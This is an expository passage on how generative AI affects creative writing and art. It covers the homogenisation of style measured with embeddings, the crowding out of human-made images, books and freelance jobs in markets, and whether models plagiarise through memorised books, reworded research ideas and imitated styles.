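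### How to measure whether texts are becoming alike

A model can homogenise writing even if it helps every writer. Researchers usually measure homogenisation with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They treat each list as a vector, or arrow, and compare two texts by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. This cosine similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

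Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single one has an obvious meaning. Imagine a toy version with two, the first for how much a sea story is about treasure and the second for how much it is about monsters:

- Ana's story is all treasure: (1, 0).
- Ben's story is mostly monsters with some treasure: (0.6, 0.8).
- Cleo's story is all monsters: (0, 1).

Each arrow has length 1, so the similarity of two stories is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. This gives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 for Ana and Ben, 0 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.8 for Ben and Cleo. The average is about 0.47.

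Now suppose a model suggests that Ana add a monster to guard her treasure, and her story moves to (0.8, 0.6). Its similarity to Ben's story rises to 0.96, and its similarity to Cleo's rises to 0.6. The average similarity among the three stories is now about 0.79. Ana's story may well be better, but all three stories now have a monster.

Doshi and Hauser used a version of this measure that compared each story with the average of all the others written under the same conditions and multiplied the result by 100. Access to one GPT-4 idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Both increases were about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among stories that people wrote alone. Stories written with access were also closer to the model's ideas, which suggests that writers anchored on what they saw.

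Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by taking the idea, because readers judge one story at a time, but the stories become less varied as more writers do this. The study's design probably added to the similarity, because everyone who requested an idea on a given topic sent GPT-4 the same prompt. The stories were also only eight sentences long. Published that March, *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) had already found that both articles and stories by different people became less diverse when ChatGPT generated the content.

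Language models pull people's writing towards a common style partly because they work by predicting the next piece of text, which favours likely continuations over rare ones. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) describes this effect and notes that training on human ratings makes answers more helpful but has reduced stylistic variety further. The paper adds that the common style is not neutral, and reviews a study in which generated college application essays resembled those of affluent applicants.

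### Whose ideas, and whose polish

The loss of variety depends on which part of the work the model does. In March 2026, Dong and Yakura asked 644 people, about half of them non-native English speakers, to write metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through a very boring class. Each answer had the form "It feels like ___. This is because ___."

Some people wrote alone. Others first received five suggested metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o. A third group had to invent their own metaphor before receiving five suggested explanations for it. The table gives each metaphor's average similarity to the others on the same topic, so a higher number means less variety.

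| How people wrote | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Model suggested the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Model suggested only the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Without a model, the non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than the native speakers, and raters judged them to be about as good. When the model supplied the metaphors, both groups' metaphors became more alike, and the non-native speakers' advantage in variety was no longer detectable. When the model supplied only the explanations, the metaphors stayed nearly as varied as those of people writing alone.

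When Dong and Yakura measured each metaphor together with its explanation, people who had a model's help only with the explanations produced work that was more alike than that of people who wrote alone. They call this kind of help "refinement", but it goes further than polishing. If someone writes that a class felt like waiting for a bus in the wrong town, her explanation of the comparison says what the boredom was like for her. If a model writes that explanation, it may supply a reason she never had.

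The ratings gave people little incentive to choose the option that preserved variety. Suggested metaphors made both groups' answers more apt, but help with explanations alone did not change non-native speakers' ratings. Suggested metaphors raised ratings for novelty and surprise mostly among the weakest answers and did little for the best. Non-native speakers could also work with the model in their own language, and the 84 who did so produced the most varied metaphors. The language may not be the cause, because these people chose to use it.

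Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, reached a compatible result with stories. Each story went through six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Either a different person or GPT-4 Turbo carried out each step. Stories made entirely by people averaged 0.53 for diversity and those made entirely by the model averaged 0.19, on a scale where 0 means that all stories on a prompt are identical in meaning. For example, two of the model's stories on the same prompt, from separate runs, were both about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for a lost daughter. But readers rated the model's stories as more creative, 5.10 against 4.35 out of 7.

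The researchers then gave people a single role and left the rest to the model. When people only reviewed the drafts, the final stories scored 0.21 for variety, barely above the model's own. The score was 0.28 when people wrote the draft from the model's plan and the model revised it, 0.36 when people wrote the plan, and 0.40 when people made the revisions, including the last one. Stories that people planned were rated close to the model's own, while stories that people revised tended to be rated lower, though that difference was not statistically reliable.

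The weak effect of reviewing matters because many people work with a chatbot by asking for a draft, saying what they dislike and asking for another. Li and colleagues found that the model's revisions often reflected little of the advice, so people's opinions did little to change the story. People also enjoyed reviewing less than writing. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and newer ones may respond better to criticism.

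### One assistant for everyone, or one each

These experiments lasted minutes. To work out what could happen if people kept using assistants for years, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, built a mathematical model of writers and their assistants. It represents a style as a set of frequencies for features such as words and sentence patterns. Each writer has a preferred style, r, and a shared assistant has a style of its own, q. With every use, the writer moves closer to a blend of the two:

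(1 − λ) × r + λ × q

Here λ (lambda) is the pressure to conform, from 0 for a writer who ignores the assistant's style to 1 for one who adopts it completely. Each writer ends up with a blend of their own style and the assistant's, so if they all have the same λ, any difference between two of them shrinks to 1 − λ of its original size. If λ is 0.5, half of the difference remains. Retraining the shared assistant on its users' writing moves the common style everyone drifts towards but doesn't widen the gaps between people.

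A personal assistant that learns from its own user preserves more of the difference between writers. If ρ (rho) is the share of its new learning that comes from that user, with the rest coming from everybody, the fraction that survives is (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ). If λ is 0.5, three quarters of the difference survives when ρ is two thirds, and all of it survives when ρ is 1. In a simulation of 100 writers, full personalisation left about three times as much diversity as no personalisation.

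Thejaswi and colleagues also give Doshi and Hauser's dilemma a precise form. In their model, writers choose λ by weighing the reward for sounding like everyone else (b), the discomfort of leaving their own style (c) and the benefit of standing out (θ). When one writer sounds different from another, both stand out, but each considers only their own benefit when choosing. If b is 3 and c and θ are both 1, self-interested writers choose a λ of two thirds, although one half would be best for the group. If nobody values standing out, θ is 0 and the two levels are the same, so convergence is useful standardisation.

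Nobody has measured λ or θ for real writers, so these results show only what could happen under the stated assumptions. The equations also leave out ideas and treat each writer's preferred style as fixed, whereas Weinberg and colleagues' lead author changed how he talked because he knew a model would learn from it. A personal assistant can preserve a person's voice only as it appears in the training data.

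### Evidence that points the other way

Some of the convergence began before chatbots. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) tested how well software could identify academics' native language from their English abstracts in three periods. Accuracy fell over time, but the larger drop came before language models were widely used. People were already smoothing out their English, perhaps with earlier translation and grammar software. When Utami and Sasano had recent models rewrite abstracts, however, traces of the native language faded more than they had across the three periods, so heavier use of models could still speed up the convergence.

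The loss of variety can also be small, and the design of the tool affects it. In Kumar and colleagues' essay experiment, the average similarity of people's ideas was 0.735 for those who wrote alone, 0.748 for those with one assistant, and 0.737 for those with two assistants in different roles, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. For example, on an argumentative essay, one assistant raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. Having two assistants appears to have prevented the convergence, but the difference between one and two was not quite statistically reliable. The experiment also changed both the number of models and their roles, so it can't show which mattered. Some people found two sets of suggestions distracting.

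Developers can also train models to vary more. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes rewarding a model for differences in genre, style, tone and names, which made its stories more varied at about the same quality. Raising the temperature, the setting for randomness, is less promising. Dong and Yakura had three models imitate their participants, using each person's age, education, first language and other details. At the models' normal settings, every set of imitations was less varied than every set of human answers. Only one setup exceeded the models' usual limit on variety, and it did so by making about one word in seven nonsense.

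A model can also add variety within a story. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), stories that people wrote alone combined an average of 3.45 genres, while stories that a model wrote for a person's approval combined 4.07. This is compatible with the other results, because a thousand stories could each mix romance, mystery and science fiction in the same way.

### Uses that keep a person's expression

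The variety of a group's work depends mostly on who comes up with the ideas. Much of that variety survives when people invent the metaphor or the plan before the model starts work. A person's voice also depends on wording, which similarity measures capture poorly. An embedding would probably place the two versions of the birthday couplet close together, so the polished one would count as the sister's own idea even though the joke and the confession are gone.

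Working with a model therefore preserves a person's own expression if she has something to say before she asks for help and can see and judge each change the model makes. Asking for comments or a list of suggested corrections meets this test more easily than asking for a new version, because she has to decide on each one. Comments can still influence her ideas. Kumar and colleagues' single assistant, which was meant to offer suggestions on the draft, made people's ideas slightly more alike. But she can easily refuse a comment, whereas changes in a rewritten page are hard to spot among sentences that look like hers.

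When a writer has a model generate a whole text from a short request, the model's text displaces her own expression. A model's light edit of a long text can do the same if she doesn't check it. But a man who speaks by typing can accept a complete sentence from a model and still mean it, because it is short enough to check. The same is true of someone who borrows a chatbot's greeting.

This test is hardest for the people with the strongest case for help. A beginner or someone writing in a second language is less likely to notice that a smooth sentence has changed the point. Someone with an established voice can tell when a sentence doesn't sound like her, but a beginner has much less to compare it with. Doshi and Hauser's writers rated their own stories about the same whether or not they had access to the model's ideas, although readers saw a clear difference, so the writers were not good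 judges of the model's effect on their stories. None of these experiments followed beginners for long enough to find out whether they develop a voice of their own while using a model.

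## Are generated works crowding out human ones?

A writer who keeps her own voice while working with a model may still find that nobody buys or reads her work. How likely this is depends on whether generated works are substitutes for human ones or complements. Two goods are substitutes if a cheaper supply of one lowers demand for the other, as with margarine and butter, and complements if it raises that demand, as with printers and ink. Generative AI can be either. A generated picture of two people shaking hands substitutes for a photographer's picture of the same scene. But the same generator complements an illustrator's work if it helps her show a client six rough ideas in an afternoon and win a commission.

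People who say that AI will replace artists may mean that artists will lose income, that audiences will stop noticing their work, or that people will stop making things themselves. These losses don't always go together. Most poets earn almost nothing from poetry, so they have little income to lose, but many care about finding readers. Someone with no customers and no readers can still write every evening. But income gives artists time to work, so an illustrator who loses her commissions and takes a warehouse job will probably draw less.

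### Pictures for sale

Stock images are generic pictures that companies license for websites and brochures. Buyers rarely care who made them, so this is a market where generated pictures should start replacing human ones early. In December 2022 a large stock-image marketplace announced that it would let artists sell generated pictures. Sellers had to label them, and the marketplace kept them out of certain markets, according to the abstract of a talk by Samuel Goldberg in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026).

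The exception gave researchers a comparison group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that artists upload 1,000 human-made pictures a month in the open markets before the change and 900 after it, while uploads in the closed markets rise by 5%, from 500 to 525. Without generated pictures, uploads in the open markets would probably also have grown by 5%, to about 1,050, so the estimated effect is a loss of 150 pictures a month rather than 100. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

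With this method, Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, found that generated pictures were substitutes for human-made ones and crowded out their production. The overall quality and variety of pictures, both offered and bought, went up. So buyers gained, while artists who worked without AI lost out. The method could overstate the loss if some artists moved from the open markets to the closed ones, because their uploads would count as both a fall in the first and a rise in the second.

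*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) describes a better outcome on a Chinese platform where customers commission art. After a capable image generator leaked online, prices fell, but orders rose so much that total revenue went up. Most of the growth came from personal rather than commercial orders, and established artists gained more than newcomers.

On the stock site, buyers choose finished pictures, so generated pictures compete directly with photographs. On the Chinese platform, buyers hire artists, who can use the generator to deliver faster and charge less. People who would never have paid the old price for a portrait of their favourite game character may then order one. But the higher revenue shows only that artists earned more in total, and many of them may have earned it by selling generated pictures.

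### Freelance jobs

Freelance platforms record every job that clients post, which makes them useful for measuring demand. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu compared job posts for different types of work on a large platform before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Within eight months, posts for jobs that a model could largely do, such as writing and coding, had fallen by 21% relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. The remaining jobs in the affected categories were more complex and paid more.

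In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed individual freelancers on Upwork, another freelancing platform. After ChatGPT appeared, those in writing-related occupations, such as copy-editing, got 2% fewer jobs per month and earned 5.2% less. A strong record didn't protect them, and the best freelancers may have lost more than others.

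These are early effects of models that are now obsolete, and they mostly concern commercial copy, which few people write to express themselves. But many people have long supported themselves by writing copy while writing other things in their spare time.

### Self-published books on Amazon

The richest data are on books. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, Amazon listed about 120,000 new e-books a month in late 2022 and about 300,000 a month by late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, estimate that more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text. Most of the growth therefore came from books with AI text, and the number without it must have changed much less. The average new book received fewer ratings and sold worse than before, mainly because people used the AI books less.

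Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, sampled 14,419 self-published novels that appeared on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026 to find out how this affected other people's books. Three of the four researchers had also run the contest between trained writers and models. They ran the full text of each novel through the AI detector Pangram and matched each novel to daily sales figures from one of the five biggest publishers. Pangram flagged more than half of the text in 2,168 of the novels (about 15%) and more than 90% of the text in nearly 1,000, Rogelberg (2026) reported for Fortune in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*.

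Chakrabarty and colleagues sorted the novels into groups by how much of the text Pangram flagged, and compared each group's share of the books with its share of the market in the first months after release:

| Text flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

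The AI-heavy books made up a smaller share of sales than of titles, but their share of copies sold rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about a fifth by spring 2026. The grouping is imperfect. The researchers counted any passage that Pangram did not label as human-written as AI text, so a novel drafted by its author and heavily edited by a model could be grouped with the AI-heavy books. Pangram also detected only 3% of the passages by fine-tuned models in the earlier contest, so some generated novels may be in the group with no AI text.

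In the most quoted result, 19.2 times as many titles were selling per quarter by early 2026 as in early 2023, but their combined revenue was only 8.9 times as high. The average title therefore earned less, although the average copy brought in about a fifth more because the number of copies sold grew only 7.3-fold. Rogelberg mistakenly took the result to mean less revenue per book sold.

Even that comparison exaggerates the effect of AI, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. In a hypothetical market with no AI, authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each novel earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. In the market's first quarter, 100 titles earn $100,000. In the thirteenth, 1,300 titles earn $220,000. The number of titles has grown 13-fold but revenue only 2.2-fold, and the average title earns $169 instead of $1,000, because most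 of the titles are now old.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, counting only pre-orders and the first 90 days of sales for each book. By this measure, novels with no AI text released in 2025 earned less on average than those released in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The drop can't be explained by the books' age or by weak AI books lowering the average. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text appeared last and was least common, and where revenue per human-written book rose by 35%.

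This is the best evidence that generated books reduce the income of people who write without AI, but it is not conclusive. Fantasy was booming in those years anyway, which may explain the exception. Revenue per book also rose in 2024 before it fell, although the number of AI books was growing the whole time. The researchers call their comparisons observational. Unlike the image marketplace, the book market had no rule that allowed AI in some genres and kept it out of others.

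AI-generated books take attention from human ones partly because bestseller lists have a fixed number of places. Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues built lists of 25 bestsellers from their own sample, which leaves out nearly all books from traditional publishers. Novels with no AI text held about 88% of the places where AI books were rarest and about 63% where they were most common. Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that a little-known author's book may not even appear among Amazon's related titles, because so many AI books match the same search terms. Readers who would have liked the book may then never find it.

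### Coral Hart's 371 titles

Coral Hart is the pseudonym of a South African romance writer who has become the best-known producer of AI novels. Before she started using AI, she had worked in publishing for 14 years and written several dozen books. According to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), she published 371 titles between February 2025 and late October 2026, or about 18 a month.

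The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots* cites a New York Times report that she produced more than 200 novels in 2025, and that one of her programs finished a novel in about 45 minutes during the interview. Her sales are harder to check. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a report that the first 200 or so novels sold about 50,000 copies. By October she estimated that she had sold more than a million books, but it is unclear whether that includes the ones she wrote without AI. She put her earnings for 2026 so far at more than $1 million.

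Hart says that simply asking a model for a novel produces trash. She chooses the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and then different models draft the book and edit it for dropped plot threads and changes in a character's eye colour. A human proofreader removes anything that still sounds machine-written. Cao's standard for authorship is whether a person's reasons shape the work as it develops, and by that standard Hart may well have authored the plots. But she uses market research to tailor many of the books to particular groups of readers, and at 18 books a month she can't have considered many of the sentences.

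Hart's defence is that her books sell and that readers return bad ones. Sales are good evidence that readers enjoyed the books, but they don't show that readers would have minded a human-written romance instead. She has also said, in a Guardian profile quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who can release a new book at least once a month, and that she knows authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters. So the pressure to publish quickly existed before language models did. Writers who produce one careful book a year were already at a disadvantage, and now they also compete with people who can publish quickly without ghostwriters. Amazon limits self-publishing authors to three new titles a day, which is about five times Hart's rate.

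Few people who try AI become as prolific as Coral Hart. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 authors after their first AI-heavy book, and only 311 published more per month than before. Authors can also make money without publishing many books. Readers spent $1.7 million on eight AI-heavy titles under the highest-earning author name in the study.

### Do cheap tools widen choice?

Defenders of cheap AI tools reply that the tools help people who could never have finished a novel or painted a poster, and give audiences more to choose from. Justified Posteriors' *The Economics of Book Slop*, a podcast episode on Reimers and Waldfogel's research, discusses a version of this argument as "shots on goal", in which authors can produce so many AI books that some will be good even if the average one is poor.

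The sales data allow a rough test of this argument. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, about 2.7% of the AI-heavy novels reached roughly the top 5% by early sales, compared with about 6.2% of those with no AI text. An author who uses AI would need to publish a bit more than twice as many novels to expect the same number of hits. That is easy for someone who can draft a novel in an afternoon, so the argument works as a description of how to succeed on Amazon.

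It is weaker as a claim about what readers gain. Reimers and Waldfogel find that the surge increased the number of books with a modest readership. They also estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. An earlier version of their paper put the gain from AI books at 7% in 2025, and the revised abstract describes it only as modest. That is small given that the number of new titles nearly tripled, but readers did gain.

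Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books are less popular mostly because of who publishes them, not because AI made a given author's books less popular. This fits the idea that AI tools bring in people with less skill or a smaller following, as defenders of the tools should expect. But a newcomer whose book almost nobody reads gains little beyond the satisfaction of making it. On the Chinese art platform, too, established artists benefited most.

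Choice can also widen while works become more alike on average. Doshi and Hauser found that stories written with a model's ideas were more alike, while Goldberg and Lam found that the variety of pictures on sale went up. If a market of 100 very different pictures gains 200 similar ones, buyers have more variety in total, even though two pictures picked at random are more alike on average. The danger comes when the similar pictures push out some of the original 100, as appears to have happened on the stock-image site.

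Could they push out all of them? *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives* (2024) presents a simple economic model in which they can't. Creators choose between working by hand and using AI, and they switch until both pay equally well:

R − C = r(λ) − c

A human-made work earns R and costs C to make. A generated work costs c and earns r(λ), where λ now stands for the share of creators who still work by hand. Generated work depends on human work for its material, so it earns nothing when λ is 0. Suppose R is 10, C is 6, c is 1 and r(λ) is 10 × λ. Working by hand then yields a profit of 4, and using AI yields the same profit only when λ is one half. If everybody switched to AI, nobody would earn anything, so some people would switch back.

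The conclusion depends on the assumption that generated work is worthless without new human work. If models can keep producing valuable work from the books and pictures they have already learned from, r(0) might be 5 instead of 0. Using AI would then always pay at least as well as working by hand, and human creators could disappear from the market. The equation also holds the earnings of human work fixed at R however much generated work there is, but Chakrabarty and colleagues' results suggest that those earnings fall as generated work increases. Human creators could therefore remain in the market while many of them earn too little to live on.

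### What artists and authors say

Artists have mixed views of AI. Juniper Lovato and colleagues surveyed 459 artists for *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024). About 62% called AI models a threat to art workers and about 45% called them a positive development for art, so at least about 7% must have held both views. These views are compatible, since a tool can produce interesting pictures and also put illustrators out of work.

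Surveys about income are gloomier. In an early 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, which drew about 800 replies, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. In 2025 Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain, of whom 39% said AI had already reduced their income and 51% thought it likely to replace their work entirely in the end. People who have lost work have more reason to answer such surveys, and a novelist whose royalties fall can't easily tell whether AI, the economy or her last book is responsible. Novelists also have no special knowledge of how good the models will become, so they may be wrong about being replaced.

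Friedman (2026) argues in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts* that the panic among writers online bears little resemblance to what literary agencies and publishing houses are doing. She may be right about traditional publishing, where editors still choose what to publish, but the measured losses come from self-publishing, which has no such selection. Even in traditional publishing, according to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, some bestselling authors have complained anonymously to Wired that large publishers are forcing AI tools into their work and that the results have included invented quotations. Those authors have kept their income and readers, and are objecting to a change in how they work.

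Other authors have adopted the tools willingly. The book-promotion service BookBub surveyed more than 1,200 authors, and about half used generative AI. Most of the rest had ethical objections or thought it added nothing to their work. Many of the users applied it to marketing and administration. For them AI complements writing by doing work that would otherwise take time away from it.

### Who keeps writing

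The hardest loss to measure is whether people stop making things, and Reimers and Waldfogel come closest to measuring it. They found that authors who were publishing before language models arrived have released more books since, but about as many without AI text as before. These authors seem to have added AI books to their usual work instead of replacing it. This is compatible with Chakrabarty and colleagues' finding that books without AI text earn less, since an author can keep writing the same number of novels for less money, at least for a while.

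Beginners may fare differently. Illustrators and copywriters have usually learned on small, badly paid jobs, and clients can now give many of those to a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes signs of weaker demand for early-career workers, which fit this pattern. If the small jobs disappear, fewer people will be paid while they learn, and the effect on novels and picture books might take a decade to appear. Reimers and Waldfogel's figures on established authors can't show this effect because they leave out everyone who would have started after 2022.

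Amateurs have no sales to lose, but the sister who wrote the birthday poem might still give up writing poems because the chatbot is quicker or because she thinks its poems are better than hers.

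## Do the models plagiarise the writers and artists they learned from?

The models that compete with novelists and illustrators learned from novels and illustrations, usually without permission. Many artists therefore feel they are losing paid work to something made from their own creations, and some critics conclude that any use of generative AI is plagiarism. *When Discourse Stalls* (2025), a paper about design research, treats this claim as a slogan that can end a discussion because it is so hard to challenge. The slogan lumps together copied words, borrowed ideas, imitated styles and the use of people's work to train the models.

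### What plagiarism is

The US Office of Research Integrity defines plagiarism as taking someone else's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit. The definition in a federal regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 93.227*, includes uncredited copying that materially misleads readers about the author's contribution. So plagiarism means taking something another person made, giving that person no credit, and presenting the result as one's own. In *AI Art is Theft* (2024), the philosopher Trystan Goetze describes it as stealing the credit for a work and the rewards that come with it. Ghostwriting doesn't count, because the ghostwriter has agreed to give up the credit.

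According to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), plagiarism harms the original author and deceives readers about the source, but it is neither a crime nor a civil wrong in itself. Copyright infringement is a legal wrong: copying protected expression without permission or a legal exception. Putting your own name on a Shakespeare sonnet, which is out of copyright, is plagiarism but not infringement, while selling pirated copies of a Harry Potter novel under J. K. Rowling's name is infringement but not plagiarism. Theft in the ordinary sense differs from both because it leaves the owner without the thing taken.

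A model can reproduce people's work, usually without credit, but the claim of authorship normally comes from the person who signs the result. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) describes how that claim can be false without anyone lying. A researcher gets a result from a language model, asks it whether the result is new, receives the reply that a search found nothing like it, and announces a discovery. Mossel calls this "automated plagiarism" because the false credit comes from how the system works, not from anyone's intention.

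Calling a model's uncredited copying plagiarism stretches the usual meaning of the word, but readers are still misled and the original author still loses credit. Whether a user who signs generated text is dishonest depends on what that person knows and what readers expect. Researchers can measure how often the models reproduce other people's work.

### How much do models copy?

A model has memorised a text or image from its training data if it can reproduce it almost exactly. Researchers showed in 2021 that language models could repeat rare passages from their training text, including personal information. In 2023 some of the same researchers showed that image generators do this too, sometimes returning low-resolution duplicates of training pictures. Goetze notes that such duplicates are uncommon overall. Most early research on text reported averages, from which a particular author can't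 tell whether a model has memorised her book.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 publicly downloadable models for memorisation of 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. For passages of about 37 words throughout each book, they calculated how likely a model was to produce the exact passage when given the text before it. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least one in a thousand.

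That is a higher bar than it may sound, because each extra word makes an exact match less likely. If a model gave each of the passage's 50 word pieces a 90% chance, it would reproduce the whole passage only 0.5% of the time. As a check, the researchers ran the test on a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from standard text such as the copyright notice, the most likely passage had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion.

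Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The great exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, which had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter novel, it produced a near-exact copy of the whole book. The table uses a stricter standard and shows how much of two books each model would reproduce at least one time in a hundred:

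| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

*Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over training. All three models had trained on both books, so training on a book doesn't mean a model will memorise it. Developers' choices also matter. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other companies had memorised about 4% and 6%.

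The heavily memorised books are often famous, probably in part because passages from them appear in many places online. This makes unnoticed plagiarism less likely, since a user who receives a page of *Harry Potter* will probably recognise it. An obscure novelist is at greater risk because readers are unlikely to notice her sentences in someone else's story. The tests found little memorisation of most books, but they covered only 200, a tiny sample, and their method undercounts memorisation. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a longer run of text before each passage, the share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* it could reproduce rose from about 12% to nearly 80%.

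Other measurements overstate the problem. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises a paper reporting that some models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after fine-tuning. That paper counted any five identical words in a row, such as "two cups on the table", as a match, whereas researchers normally require about 37. It also gave the models detailed summaries of the passages, so they could match short phrases by recombining the summary's words. In 24 of its 243 tests, the score was between 20% and 51% although no output shared more than 20 words in a row with the target passage.

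Cooper wrote the note after people considering lawsuits asked about the paper. Cooper agrees that models memorise books, and accepts the matching stretches that ran to hundreds of words as real copying, but disputes how much copying there is. The stricter standard is the right one for plagiarism, because two human novels also share plenty of five-word phrases.

### Borrowed ideas

Someone can plagiarise an idea without copying a sentence. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for borrowed methods in 50 AI-written research proposals and papers on topics the experts knew well. The experts scored each document from 1, completely original, to 5, meaning every step of its method matched one or two earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi then checked each score of 4 or 5 by writing to the earlier papers' authors.

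The source papers' authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 cases (24%), and the figure rises to 36% if cases whose authors could not be reached are included. One proposal matched a 2023 paper step by step, but called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Reviewers in an earlier study, who weren't looking for plagiarism, had missed this. Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker, did not identify the source in any confirmed case.

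The confirmations make this solid evidence that language models can pass on other people's ideas under new names. The exact rate is less certain, because the 24% comes from only 50 documents and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. Gupta and Pruthi also told the experts to presume plagiarism, and they didn't run the same test on human proposals, some of which would surely have scored a 4 or 5 too. Most of the documents came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Retrieval also can't explain everything that models produce, because a model can't retrieve the solution to a famous problem that no one has solved.

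The finding also doesn't carry over neatly to stories and poems. Sarkar (2023), in *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that academics treat an idea as separate from the words that express it, so rewording someone else's idea doesn't excuse plagiarism. In literature the words matter much more, and someone who retells *Romeo and Juliet* in her own words isn't plagiarising in the strictest sense. Shakespeare took the plot from an earlier poem. A novelist who gets a familiar plot from a model is borrowing as novelists always have, though she may wrongly believe the plot is new.

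### Why nobody can give the credit

A human writer can usually name her main influences if asked. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes how generative AI hides the connection between old works and new ones, so even a conscientious user can't credit anyone. Tools that search the web and list their sources help only partly. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* calls it "semi-plagiarism" when an AI search tool gives sources but doesn't make clear which parts of its answer they support.

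*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes that an output depends on a particular work if the model could not have produced it with that work missing from its training data. This test gives a sensible answer for a memorised novel but a strange one for an ordinary fairy tale. A model trained on thousands of fairy tales could still have written the story if any one of them had been missing, so no author gets credit under the test, even though the model couldn't have written it if all of them had been missing.

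Outsiders can't check most of what the models have borrowed. Mossel notes that none of the major commercial developers publishes its training data, except IBM for its Granite models. A user can search for a good line to see whether it is new, but an idea that the model has reworded or translated will be hard to find.

### Hollie Mengert's style

In 2022 the illustrator Hollie Mengert learned that a stranger had fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations and released the result for anyone to use. People typed her name into the prompt to get a picture in her style. The stranger was Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, and the fine-tuning took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. The writer Andy Baio interviewed both of them for *Invasive Diffusion* (2022).

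Mengert said that she would have refused if he had asked, and that clients such as Disney owned some of the pictures anyway. She didn't think the model drew much like her. It picked up brush textures and some colours and shapes, but she prides herself on expressions and relatable characters, and said that some of her drawings reflect her own life. Having her name on the model bothered her most.

Kalu thought that his model was legal and that nobody can copyright a style. He said he had used her name because he didn't want to hide her influence. When he heard how she felt, he gave the model a generic name and added a line saying she was not affiliated with it. By the definition of plagiarism, this made things worse, because he stopped crediting her. But it met her strongest objection. Her complaint was that he had used her work without consent and put her name on pictures she hadn't made,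 which is closer to forgery than to plagiarism, and she had no complaint about missing credit.

People are rarely accused of plagiarism for imitating each other's styles. Most artists learn partly by imitation, whole movements share a style, and an imitator still has to decide what to paint and usually signs her own name. Sarkar gives the example of Brueghel the Younger, who built a successful and respected career on replicating his father's designs without passing the results off as his father's. Goetze describes a fuzzy line between taking inspiration from an artist and ripping one off, but an artist who crosses it has usually copied particular designs or characters as well as a style.

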